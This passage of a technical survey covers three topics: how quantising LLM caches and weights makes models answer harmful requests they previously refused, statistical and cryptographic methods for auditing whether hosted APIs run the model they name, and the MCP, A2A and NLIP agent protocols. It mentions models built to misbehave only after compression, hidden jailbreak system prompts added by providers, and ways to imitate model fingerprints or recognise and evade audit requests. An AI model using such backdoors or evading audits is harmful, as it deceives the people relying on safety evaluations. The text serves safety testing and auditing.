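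| | Refused with 3-bit cache | Answered with 3-bit cache | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused with 16-bit cache | 184 | 25 | 209 |
| Answered with 16-bit cache | 61 | 50 | 111 |
| Total | 245 | 75 | 320 |

After compression, the model answered 25 harmful requests that it had previously refused, so F = 25 / 209 = 12.0%. It also refused 61 that it had previously answered. These new refusals don't show that it had become more careful, because its refusals also rose from 7.6% to 30.4% on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous (such as how to kill a computer process). The model had become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

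Opposite changes in individual answers can cancel out, leaving the overall score unchanged. Mixtral-8x7B refused 72.7% of the requests in AdvBench, another set of harmful prompts, both before and after 4-bit compression of the cache, although 10.6% of its refusals had flipped. Singh and colleagues cite a similar result for compressed weights from Hua and colleagues (2026), who found that up to 21% of answers on tests of social bias switched between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same. Most of these switches were on questions where the original model had been least certain.

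Models differ greatly in how much compression they tolerate. The next table gives conditional flip rates on AdvBench, in per cent, for five of the models.

| Model | 8-bit cache | 4-bit cache | 3-bit cache | 2-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 91.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 58.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7 | 15.2 | 17.1 | 80.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2 | 90.3 | 80.6 | 80.2 |
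| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 98.4 |

Qwen-2.5-7B had the most dramatic results. With a 4-bit cache, it could barely predict ordinary text and refused 97% of the safe questions in XSTest, so an operator would notice the problem at once. Mistral-7B is more worrying because its problem is harder to notice. At 4 bits, its perplexity rose by only 3%, but it lost about one in seven of its refusals.

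The flip rate also depends on the test. With a 3-bit cache, Llama's flip rate was 1.7% on AdvBench, where the model had refused 93% of requests at full precision, and 12.0% on HarmBench, where it had been much less consistent.

Most of these experiments simulated the rounding, but Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM with an FP8 cache, a setting operators use. Of 99 refusals, 7 flipped with one version of FP8 and 30 with another, which has a wider range but keeps fewer digits.

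### Compression that leaves safety intact

Moderate compression often does little harm. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tested six models of up to 9 billion weights, compressed to 8 and 4 bits per weight, on 313 forbidden requests. The largest increase in harmful answers was 2.9 percentage points, at 8 bits, in a model that already gave them 34.5% of the time. At 4 bits, no model gave more harmful answers than before compression. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 2.2%, and Qwen3-8B fell from 6.7% to 5.4%.

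Prosvirnin and colleagues also estimated which words each model was close to producing before it began to answer. In the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, words related to danger and refusal separated harmful from harmless requests slightly less well at 4 bits. This could be an early sign of damage that the 313 requests did not expose, but it is only a correlation so far, and the model's harmful answers fell from 20.4% to 18.8%.

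The best evidence on a large recent model comes from its developer. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion weights that the company released at three precisions. The 4-bit version takes up 273.5 GiB instead of 934 GiB and runs on four GPUs instead of eight.

| Beam version | Harmful requests refused or redirected (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
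|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (BF16) | 88.9 | 81.5 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 89.7 | 81.6 |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 88.5 | 82.1 |

These differences are small, and the test covers harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The "4-bit" version was also compressed conservatively. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of weights, called experts. Reflection compressed only the experts and left the rest, including the attention layers, at 16 bits or more.

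The report gives average refusal rates, but not how many requests the 4-bit model answered that the original had refused. A fall from 88.9% to 88.5% could mean that the 4-bit model answered about 0.5% of the requests the original refused, or nearly 13% if it also refused everything the original had answered. The true figure is probably near the low end, because the 4-bit model's most likely next token matched the original's 96.8% of the time on long coding sessions. Reflection could settle the matter by publishing the results for each request.

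Accuracy results for other large models are also reassuring. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, found that NVFP4 lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 points for a model with 375 billion weights and 1.1 points for one with 32 billion. Kadadekar's results show, however, that measuring accuracy cannot replace testing refusals.

### Repairing a compressed model

Xu and colleagues trace much of the damage to outliers like the 7.20 in the example above. A few of the cache's channels, which are positions in the lists of keys and values, have very large values. If they share a scale with the channels that help produce refusals, rounding can wipe out the smaller signal. One remedy is to use separate scales for small groups of channels, but this fails if the refusal signal lies in the large channels themselves or if many layers contribute to the damage. Another is to keep the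 most sensitive layers at 16 bits.

The right choice depends on the model, as these conditional flip rates on AdvBench show.

| Model and cache precision | No repair (%) | First two layers at 16 bits (%) | Separate scale for every 64 channels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 90.3 | 1.9 | 88.2 |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 15.2 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | 92.0 | 79.2 | 2.7 |

To choose between them, Xu and colleagues first compress one layer at a time to find where refusals are most fragile. They then compress that layer again with a separate scale for each channel and see how many of the lost refusals come back. The procedure takes about 35 minutes of GPU time. The repairs in the table increase the size of the cache by only 7% for Qwen and about 3% for the other two models. They do not always restore every lost refusal. Mistral still loses 7.3% of its refusals after the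 repair, compared with a loss of only 2.7% with an unrepaired 8-bit cache.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) proposes a similar idea for weights, protecting those that matter most for safety, and tests the result on harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic.

### What to test after compression

The operator should test the exact file and settings that customers will use, including the cache format. They should compare the results with those of the original model, run in the same engine with the same chat template, because otherwise a template error could look like damage from rounding. Running the original twice under normal load shows how many answers change without compression. Someone can also design a model to misbehave only after compression, so testing the original doesn't show that the compressed copy is safe.

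The requests should include plainly harmful ones, borderline ones, jailbreaks and harmless ones that sound dangerous, in the languages that customers speak. The test should also include longer conversations. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 75% of its refusals in conversations where the user built up trust or changed the context, while Mistral-7B lost none. The operator of the shop's customer service agent would add the critical cases from its own list, such as refunds outside the 30-day limit, and check the agent's tool calls as well as its replies.

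Testers should report the results in the two-by-two table above, separately for harmful and harmless requests, with the conditional flip rate and its margin of error. A hundred requests are enough to detect a collapse but not to rule out a modest loss. For example, the 7 flips out of 99 in vLLM are compatible with a true rate from 3.5% to 13.9%. Human reviewers should read at least the answers that flipped, since automated judges can differ on what counts as a refusal.

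An operator with dozens of compressed copies may want a quicker screen to decide which to test first. Kadadekar based one on how refusals begin. An undamaged model tends to open its refusals with the same few phrases, while the damaged copies opened theirs in more varied ways and wrote longer refusals. The score flagged all nine hidden-danger rows and one near miss, and it placed 23 of the 45 compressed copies in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar chose the score's components and thresholds on the same 45 copies, so it may do worse on others. Computing the score also requires running harmful requests through every copy, which already gives the operator most of what is needed to count the flips directly.

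## Checking that a hosted service runs the model it names

When a customer uses an open-weight model through a provider's API, the response contains text and a model name, but nothing that proves the named model produced the text. The provider could save money by heavily compressing the model or sending some requests to a cheaper one, or it could misconfigure the model by accident. In each case, a safety evaluation of the original model may not apply to the hosted service.

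### What a "compatible" API leaves open

Many providers advertise an "OpenAI-compatible" API, which accepts requests and returns replies in the same format as OpenAI's. A developer can therefore often switch providers by changing a web address, an access key and a model name. Some providers also support Anthropic's format.

Compatibility in this sense covers the transport and syntactic facets of interoperability. It doesn't show which weights the provider runs, at what precision, or with what hidden instructions and filters. The provider may also ignore some settings in a request. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts to 36 hosted endpoints at temperatures of 0 and 1, and six endpoints showed no clear sign of using the temperature setting. An evaluator who asked one of those services for its most likely answer might get a randomly sampled one without warning.

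Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, argue that a model's name is too little to identify what a customer is using. They define a "service object" with eight parts:

S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t).

Here v is the version of the model, p the provider, π the API format, W the amount of text the service accepts at once, C the price, L the speed, R the reliability (including how the service reports errors) and t the time of measurement. Every safety test result needs a date because a provider can change the service overnight. The definition has no separate terms for precision, hidden instructions or filters, which a safety evaluator would want to add.

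From October to December 2025, an average of 12.2 of the 18 providers measured offered each tested model in OpenAI's format, and 3.6 offered it in Anthropic's. A company that had built its agent on Anthropic's format would have had far fewer providers to switch to if its own got worse.

Providers also reported errors inconsistently. Web servers answer each request with a standard status code. A code of 200 means success, codes in the 400s mean a faulty request, and codes in the 500s mean a server fault. Li and colleagues give these examples.

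| Status code | What came with it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Nothing | A failed request looks like an empty answer |
| 200 | An error message | The code indicates success |
| 400 | A report of a fault in the server | The code points to the customer's request |
| 500 | "Unknown error" | The customer's software cannot tell what to do next |
| 503 | Nothing | The customer gets no explanation |

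The two cases with code 200 are the most harmful in a safety test, because a harness that relies on the code will save them as the model's answers. This happened with the rejected tool calls in Tang and Zheng's tests.

The team works for QingCheng.AI, whose AI Ping service carried the requests they measured, and discloses this as a potential conflict of interest. The conflict matters most for their finding that choosing a provider for each request cut the cost of one model by 37.8%, since that result favours companies that route requests. The counts of API formats are less open to this kind of bias. The team gives examples of errors without exact frequencies, so readers can't tell how common each fault is.

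### Model Equality Testing

Measuring behavioural equivalence directly would require knowing the probability of every possible answer. A customer sees only the answers, and long answers almost never repeat word for word. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore treats the problem as a statistical test on two samples of text. The auditor gets the reference sample by running the published weights, and the other by sending the same prompts to the service with the same settings.

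The null hypothesis is that the service gives the same distribution of answers as the reference model for every prompt in the test. The alternative is that the distributions differ for at least one prompt.

The test measures the gap between the two samples with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For one prompt, this is

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where y and y′ are two independent answers from the reference, z and z′ are two from the service, E is the average over such pairs, and k is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two answers are. If both sources are the same, answers resemble each other as much across the two samples as within them, and the MMD is zero. For several prompts, the auditor averages the result.

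Gao and colleagues got the best results with a simple kernel that counts the positions at which two sequences match. It is based on the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which they differ. Suppose the reference gives the answers (a, b, c) and (a, b, d) to a prompt, where each letter stands for a token, and the service gives (a, e, f) and (a, e, c). The two reference answers match in 2 positions, and so do the two service answers. The four pairs made of one reference answer and one service answer match in 1, 2, 1 and 1 positions, an average of 1.25. Leaving out comparisons of an answer with itself, the statistic is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.25 = 1.5.

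To find out whether 1.5 is large, the auditor can use a permutation test. If the service runs the reference model, all four answers come from the same model, so dividing them into two pairs any other way should give a similar statistic. There are only three ways in total to divide them.

| Division of the answers | Matches within each pair | Average matches across pairs | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
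| abc, abd / aef, aec (the real one) | 2 and 2 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| abc, aec / abd, aef | 2 and 1 | 1.50 | 0 |
| abc, aef / abd, aec | 1 and 1 | 1.75 | −1.5 |

The p-value is the share of divisions with a statistic at least as large as the real one. The real division gives the largest of the three values, so the p-value is 1/3, which is the lowest possible with three divisions and is no evidence of a difference. With five answers from each source, there would be 126 divisions, and the p-value could be as low as 0.8%.

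In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the Hamming test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The differences came from quantisation and from watermarks, which are statistical patterns a provider adds to text so that it can recognise the text later. The test had much less power to tell 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, but few customers would object to that change.

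In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference versions. Eleven failed, including all four from Perplexity, whose version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. These results are now out of date because the models are old and one of the companies has withdrawn its endpoints, but the study showed that an outsider could run such an audit for less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The team did not share the results with any provider before publication, and they released their code and data.

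A service can fail the test without being worse or less safe. On a set of programming tasks, the MMD between two services correlated only moderately with the gap in their accuracy. An auditor who cares about refusals can choose prompts and a kernel that measure them. If the kernel k is 1 when both answers are refusals and 0 otherwise, the MMD for one prompt is (r − s)², where r and s are the probabilities of refusal in the reference and the service. Averaging these squares over the prompts keeps a rise in refusals on one prompt from cancelling a fall on another, which can happen when comparing overall refusal rates.

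### Ranking the service's answer among local ones

Sending the same prompt ten times looks unusual, so a dishonest provider could learn to recognise such requests and answer them with the real model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt only once and use real questions from chatbot users.

For each prompt, the auditor collects one answer from the service and 100 from a local copy of the model, then uses the local copy to score all 101. At each token in an answer, the local copy lists all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' positions in these lists. If the service runs the same model, its answer's score is equally likely to take any rank among the 101. Over 100 prompts, these ranks should be spread evenly, which the auditor checks with a standard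 test (Cramér–von Mises).

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that replaced anywhere from none to all of the answers, and averaged the detection rate over that range. The average was 86% to 90% when the provider had added hidden instructions that jailbreak the model, 39% to 64% for 4-bit copies, and 5% to 13% for 8-bit copies, which is hardly better than the false-alarm rate of 5%. The high detection rate for jailbreaks is useful for safety because such instructions can undo a model's refusals without changing its weights.

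The rank test was also less sensitive to formatting. The Hamming test always flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service, while the rank test flagged it 19% of the time. The service omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position so they no longer lined up. After the researchers restored the space, the Hamming test flagged the service 21% of the time.

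### Allowing for honest differences

The missing space is a harmless example of a wider problem. Honest providers choose their own temperature and cut-offs for unlikely tokens. They may also add penalties for repetition or a default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the customer's message). Inference engines introduce further differences. Providers rarely document these settings, and each one changes the distribution of answers. A test that compares every service with one reference setup will therefore wrongly flag some honest providers.

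API-TAIL, which Mei and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies published in October 2026, relies on a difference in how honest settings and partial substitution affect a batch of answers. A higher temperature makes the whole batch somewhat less probable under the claimed model. If the provider sends a tenth of the requests to another model, most answers look normal and a few stand out as improbable.

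The auditor sends a few hundred different prompts, collects one answer to each and runs the claimed model locally to analyse them:

1. Score each answer. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gave it. With sₜ as the surprisal of token t, Hₜ as its expected value and σₜ² as its variance, the score is z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²). An answer with z = 3 is three standard deviations more surprising than the model's own answers usually are.
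2. Find the temperature between 0.30 and 1.80 at which the scores of the whole batch add up as nearly as possible to zero. This removes most of the shift that honest settings cause.
3. Count the answers that still score above 3, and compare the count with a threshold.

The auditor sets the threshold by generating answers locally under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. For each combination, the auditor finds the count that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time, then uses the highest of these counts as the threshold. For batches of 200 answers, the threshold was between 5 and 8.

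The list of legitimate settings has to be realistic. In one test, Mei and colleagues removed the penalties for repeated tokens from the list, and the method flagged the model developer's own service in 26.9% of audits. With the penalties included, the rate was at most 3.5%.

The researchers tested the method on 26 endpoints that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. This figure assumes that the providers were honest, which the researchers judged from documentation and a short test of the temperature setting. If a provider was cheating, its low rate means the method failed to detect the cheating.

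The next table shows how often the method detected substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B in batches of 200 requests. Short answers had up to 30 tokens and long ones up to 400. The researchers built the batches by mixing in answers from other models' real services.

| Substitute | Short answers, 10% replaced (%) | Long answers, 5% replaced (%) | Long answers, 10% replaced (%) | Long answers, 25% replaced (%) |
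|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83 | 69 | 99 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73 | 74 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | 33 | 19 | 69 | 98 |
| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's platform | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Models from another family were easy to detect. The hardest to detect was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the same model. When its long answers came from the developer's own platform, the method almost never detected it, and doubling the number of requests to 400 did not help. An old release is also a very plausible substitute, because a provider may not have updated its servers. If the developer fixed a safety problem between the two releases, the customer would not get the fix, and this audit would probably not reveal that.

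The method isn't meant to detect compression either. It treats compressed copies as legitimate, and three Qwen endpoints running at 4 bits passed nearly every audit. Because some compressed copies answer many harmful requests that the original model would refuse, passing the audit cannot replace a test on harmful requests.

An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. In the same comparison, versions of the Hamming and rank tests never detected 10% substitution once their thresholds also had to allow for all the legitimate settings. Mei and colleagues adapted those tests themselves, so the tests' creators might get better results, but the result shows how much statistical power an auditor can lose by allowing for legitimate variation.

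### Checking tool calls on Kimi K2

A developer building an agent can check a service more directly by counting correct tool calls. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight model Kimi K2, began doing this after customers complained that the model performed worse on some providers' services. The company's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to a provider and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own API.

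One measure is whether the model calls a tool at the same times as it does on the official API. Precision is the share of the provider's tool calls that the official API also made, and recall is the share of the official API's calls that the provider also made. The score, F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The other measure, schema accuracy, is the share of calls whose contents fit the format the tool requires. These are some results for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, tested on 15 November 2025.

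| Service | Tool calls | Valid calls | Schema accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (official) | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100 | – |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100 | 80 or more |
| vLLM, run directly | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.00 | 80 or more |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 71.96 | 80 or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100 | 69.52 |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.47 | 50.60 |

Groq's calls were all valid, but the model often made them at different times from the official API. Together's timing was acceptable, but more than a quarter of its calls were invalid. The official API's results also varied between runs. When Moonshot ran it several times, the average F1 was 84%, so the company accepts any score above 80%.

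vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer tracked down the faults behind one such result. On the same set of requests, Moonshot's API had made 1,286 valid tool calls. The engineer's first attempt with vLLM produced 218, although the weights were the official ones. There were three causes:

- For security reasons, vLLM passed the chat template only those settings that the template's code openly declared. This dropped the setting that adds a marker for the start of the assistant's reply, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text.
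- vLLM turned empty messages into a list with one empty item. The template expected text and copied the list's programming notation into the prompt.
- Kimi K2 expects the labels of earlier tool calls to follow a certain pattern. When a conversation contained labels from another system, the model sometimes imitated them, and vLLM discarded the new call because it could not read the label. Moonshot's API avoids this by renaming old labels before the model sees them.

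After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007. The F1 score was 83.57%, almost the same as when the official API was compared with itself, so the model was now calling tools at the right times. The remaining 318 calls were invalid, some because the model called tools that were not available in the current request, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's API blocks such calls with a component called the Enforcer, which vLLM did not have at the time.

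The Enforcer can make a model look safer on the official API than it is elsewhere. Suppose the shop's agent loses its permission to issue refunds halfway through a conversation. On Moonshot's service, the model could not call the refund tool again, but a server running the same weights without the Enforcer might let it try. The shop's own software should reject such a call in any case.

*Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which Moonshot AI published with Kimi K2.6, describes a later, expanded version of the project with six checks. The provider first has to show that it enforces the right settings, such as a temperature of 1.0. The other checks cover reading text in images, answering questions about pictures, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. Moonshot uses the long answers to catch cache errors and quantisation damage that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15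 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. None of the checks measures how often the model refuses requests, which can fall even when the quality of its answers doesn't.

Moonshot itself sells access to the model, and its announcement, *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), also promotes the official API's performance. Since that API is the standard of comparison, a provider that improved on it could lose points. Outsiders can at least repeat the tool-call test, because Moonshot has published half of the requests and EvalScope, an evaluation tool, includes them. But publishing them makes it easier for a dishonest provider to recognise the requests and treat them differently.

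### Proofs and attestation

All of these tests judge a service by its output. A provider that is willing to cooperate can offer stronger evidence.

In hardware attestation, the model runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of a chip that isolates a program from everything else on the machine. The chip computes a cryptographic hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. A customer can check that the hash belongs to an approved engine and set of weights. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that attestation slows NVIDIA's H100 chip by about 20%. Only certain NVIDIA chips support attestation for large models, so companies that use other chips, such as Google's TPUs, would need an expensive redesign.

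Verifiable computation needs no special chip. The provider publishes a commitment, a hash that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them, and attaches a mathematical proof to each answer showing that those weights produced it. Producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. Existing systems for language models also require whole-number arithmetic, which runs inefficiently on GPUs.

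Guo and colleagues reduce the work by proving only a small random sample of answers. While the service runs, the provider records the probabilities behind each token it picks and sends the customer a hash of this record, so that it cannot change the record later. An auditor who has posed as a customer then asks for proof of certain answers. For each one, the provider reruns the committed model at 32 bits and forces it to use the same tokens as the original answer, so that a small rounding difference can't lead the two runs to choose different tokens. The provider then proves how far apart the two sets of probabilities are at each step, without revealing the weights.

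For Llama 3 70B, the total variation distance between the two was above 0.1 at 0.017% of steps when the service ran at 16 bits, as promised. The share was 1.7% when it secretly ran at 8 bits and 11% when it used the 8-billion-weight Llama instead. A single answer often gives too little evidence, and the method flagged as few as 1.3% of the answers from 8-bit copies, but the auditor can check many answers. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the audit detects 1% of those, each request has a 0.1% chance of exposing it, and 3,000 requests together have a 95% chance.

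Recording the probabilities slowed the service by 1% or less. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, which is practical for a few thousand requests out of billions. The prototype still relies on trusted hardware, because it runs the proofs in a protected area of an ordinary processor. The calculation also assumes that the provider cheats often and cannot tell the auditor from other customers. This is reasonable for a provider that wants to save money, since rare cheating saves little, but it doesn't cover someone who changes the model for a few chosen customers.

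| Method | What the auditor needs | Provider must cooperate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | The weights, or a trusted service that runs the same model | No | Can miss similar models and rare substitution |
| Proof for every answer | A commitment to the weights | Yes | Far too slow for large models |
| Proofs for a random sample | A commitment, and requests that look ordinary | Yes | Can miss rare or targeted changes |
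| Hardware attestation | Trust in the chip maker, and a list of approved software and weights | Yes | Works only on certain chips |

### When the auditor cannot run the model

The rank test and API-TAIL both need a local copy of the weights, so they do not work for closed models such as GPT or Claude. An auditor can still compare a reseller's API with the developer's own.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, checks which model a service is running by asking trivial questions, such as asking for a random number between 1 and 100. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. In 30 attempts, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner collected answers to ten such questions in four languages from 165 models, for less than $35 in total. The distance between two services is the average difference between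 their distributions of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the distance threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the method wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of false ones. With about 120 requests instead of the full set, the error rate was 10.6%.

These error rates come from comparing each model with itself on the same mix of providers. Models are harder to tell apart across providers. The median distance was 0.140 between two samples from one model, 0.227 between two providers of the same model and 0.463 between different models. The distances for ten of 34 pairs of providers fell within the range typical of different models. The distance between GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 on OpenAI's own service was 0.392. Bruckner does not treat such distances as proof of fraud, since an update or a compression that the developer had approved could have the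 same effect.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, use random numbers and strings in a similar way and can also estimate how many requests a service sends to a known substitute. Their test flagged as different 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same model, which they attribute to differences in quantisation and kernels. The test is good at showing that two services differ, but the customer still has to find out whether the difference matters. Zhang and colleagues also cite work in which other researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint, so a provider determined to cheat might pass the test.

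Models that always reason before they answer are harder to check. Bruckner left them out because the hidden reasoning changes how the model arrives at its answer.

If only the developer offers a model, an auditor has no second service to compare and can only check the service against its own past. Gao and colleagues point out that their test works with earlier answers from the same API as the reference. Safety evaluators could save a few hundred answers on the day of their tests and repeat the prompts every week. If the answers clearly changed, the evaluators would know to test again, though they would not know what had changed in the service.

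This cannot show that the public service ever ran the model the evaluators tested, because the developer may have given them a different version. Sampled proofs could show that the versions match without revealing the weights. The evaluators would have to record a hash of the weights they tested, and the developer would have to prove that its public service uses weights with the same hash. The proof would not cover filters or hidden instructions unless the hash included them too.

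## How protocols connect models to tools and to other agents

Many connections between agents and other software use one of two open protocols. Anthropic introduced MCP (Model Context Protocol), which connects agents to tools and data, in November 2024. Google published A2A (Agent2Agent), which lets agents hand tasks to other agents, in April 2025. Both define the message format and how the two sides find each other. Neither can guarantee that a tool matches its description, or that an agent uses its permissions only for the task the user intended.

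### Booking a courier through both protocols

Suppose the shop's agent has to arrange for a courier to collect a broken kettle. The shop keeps its available collection times in an online calendar that has an MCP server, a program that offers tools to AI applications. The courier company has its own agent, which takes bookings over A2A.

The shop's application contains an MCP client, which exchanges messages with the server. The model only writes the tool calls. Before the client can use the calendar, it needs permission, which MCP handles through OAuth, a common standard that lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a part of the specification, sets out the steps:

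1. The client sends a request without a token. The calendar server rejects it and names its authorization server, the service that issues tokens for the calendar.
2. The client opens a web page where a shop employee logs in and approves certain permissions, such as reading the calendar.
3. The authorization server gives the client an access token that is valid only for this calendar server.
4. The client attaches the token to every request, and the calendar server checks it each time. The server must not pass the token on to other services.

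Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a server may also accept requests from anyone.

The client can now ask which tools exist and call one. These are the messages in simplified form.

| Step | Message |
|---|---|
| The client asks for the tools | `{"method": "tools/list"}` |
| The server lists them | `{"name": "find_slots", "description": "Lists free collection times", "input": "day"}` |
| The client calls one | `{"method": "tools/call", "name": "find_slots", "day": "2026-12-09"}` |
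| The server returns the result | `{"content": "10:00, 14:00", "isError": false}` |

The client passes each tool's description to the model, which relies on these descriptions to choose a tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but the protocol does not require any particular form of approval. An application may therefore make calls without asking anyone.

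Next, the shop's agent fetches the courier's agent card, a file at a standard web address that lists the agent's skills, network addresses and accepted login methods. A2A treats the other agent as opaque (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*), so the shop sees the card and the progress of its task, but not the courier's model, tools or plans.

| Step | Message |
|---|---|
| The shop's agent sends the booking | `{"method": "SendMessage", "text": "Collect one kettle on 9 December at 10:00"}` |
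| The courier's agent opens a task | `{"task": "task-7", "state": "TASK_STATE_WORKING"}` |
| It pauses for approval | `{"task": "task-7", "state": "TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED", "text": "Approve a charge of £6"}` |
| It finishes | `{"task": "task-7", "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED", "result": "Booking K482"}` |

The request for approval does not itself grant any permission. If the courier needs new credentials, the shop should send them over a separate channel, because every agent in a chain could read credentials included in the messages. If the shop's agent is working for another agent, it could pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person.

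The two protocols divide the checks as follows.

| Step | Who proves its identity to whom | Who grants permission |
|---|---|---|
| Using the calendar | The shop's client shows its token to the calendar server | A shop employee, through the authorization server |
| Reading the agent card | The courier's website identifies itself through HTTPS, and the card may carry a signature | Nobody, because the card is public |
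| Sending the booking | The shop's agent shows its credentials to the courier's server | The shop lets its agent book, and the courier decides what the shop's account may do |
| Approving the charge | The courier's server checks the shop's credentials again | A shop employee, or the agent if the shop has given it that authority |

An early version of the A2A specification requires the server to authenticate every request, but leaves the two companies to arrange the credentials beforehand. Ghumare points out that the signature on the card protects only the card's integrity. The shop still has to decide whether it trusts whoever holds the key.

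### What MCP changed in July 2026

The version of MCP released on 28 July 2026 is not compatible with earlier ones at the level of individual messages. Previously, client and server began with a handshake to agree on a protocol version and capabilities, and the server could issue a session number for the client to repeat in every later request. The new version removes both, according to the official list of changes, Model Context Protocol (2026). The protocol is now stateless: each request carries everything the server needs to process it, so any copy of the server can answer. A client can optionally send a new request, `server/discover`, to find out beforehand what a server supports, and the server must answer it.

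Many services still have to keep information between calls, such as a half-finished booking. The server can now give the model a reference, such as "booking-31", to repeat in later calls. Under the specification, the reference only identifies the booking, so a server with authentication should check on each call that the caller has a right to that booking. On a server without authentication, anyone who learns the reference can use it. The reference also passes through the model's context, so it could end up in a reply or a log.

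Functions outside the protocol's core are now optional extensions with their own version numbers. One handles long-running tasks, and another, MCP Apps, lets a server supply an interactive page that the application displays in an isolated frame. Two products that support the July version can therefore differ in what a server can do in them, so a safety evaluator should record which extensions were switched on.

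The project's preview of the release, Model Context Protocol (2026), also describes several changes to authorisation, including these two:

- The client must check which authorization server sent a response, if the response names one. This helps to prevent a malicious authorization server from obtaining a login code that belongs to an honest one. But a client may still accept a response with no name from a server that has not promised to include one.
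- A client may use its credentials only with the authorization server that issued them.

According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the project is also phasing out dynamic client registration, which lets any client register itself automatically with an authorization server. Instead, a client should identify itself by a web address where it publishes its details. The old method still works for now.

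Each request now also has a header naming the tool it calls. A company's gateway, a checkpoint for network traffic, can therefore block the refund tool for some users without reading the rest of the message.

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) argues that these changes apply established OAuth practice to agents rather than create a new security model. That seems right, but it also limits the changes, because OAuth controls which program may use which service without checking whether a permitted call serves the user's purpose. Permissions can also build up during a long task, because a client that needs one more permission asks for a new token that covers the earlier ones too.

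### Ecma's natural-language protocol

In December 2025 Ecma International, the body that standardises JavaScript, adopted the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), which has a looser design. *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (Xing, Topaloglu et al., 2026) describes NLIP as an envelope around ordinary language. A message needs only a format, a subformat and the content, for example "text", "English" and "Please collect one kettle on 9 December at 10:00". A model on each side translates the content into whatever form its own software uses, so either company can reorganise its database without breaking the connection.

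The drawback is that a translation can go wrong. Xing and colleagues warn of "semantic drift", in which context or a specialised meaning gets lost between systems. They suggest adding labelled data to the text, such as a location marked as the pick-up point. A2A messages may also contain free text, so they have the same problem. The main difference is that A2A defines a fixed set of task states, while NLIP leaves the agents to work out how to track a job.

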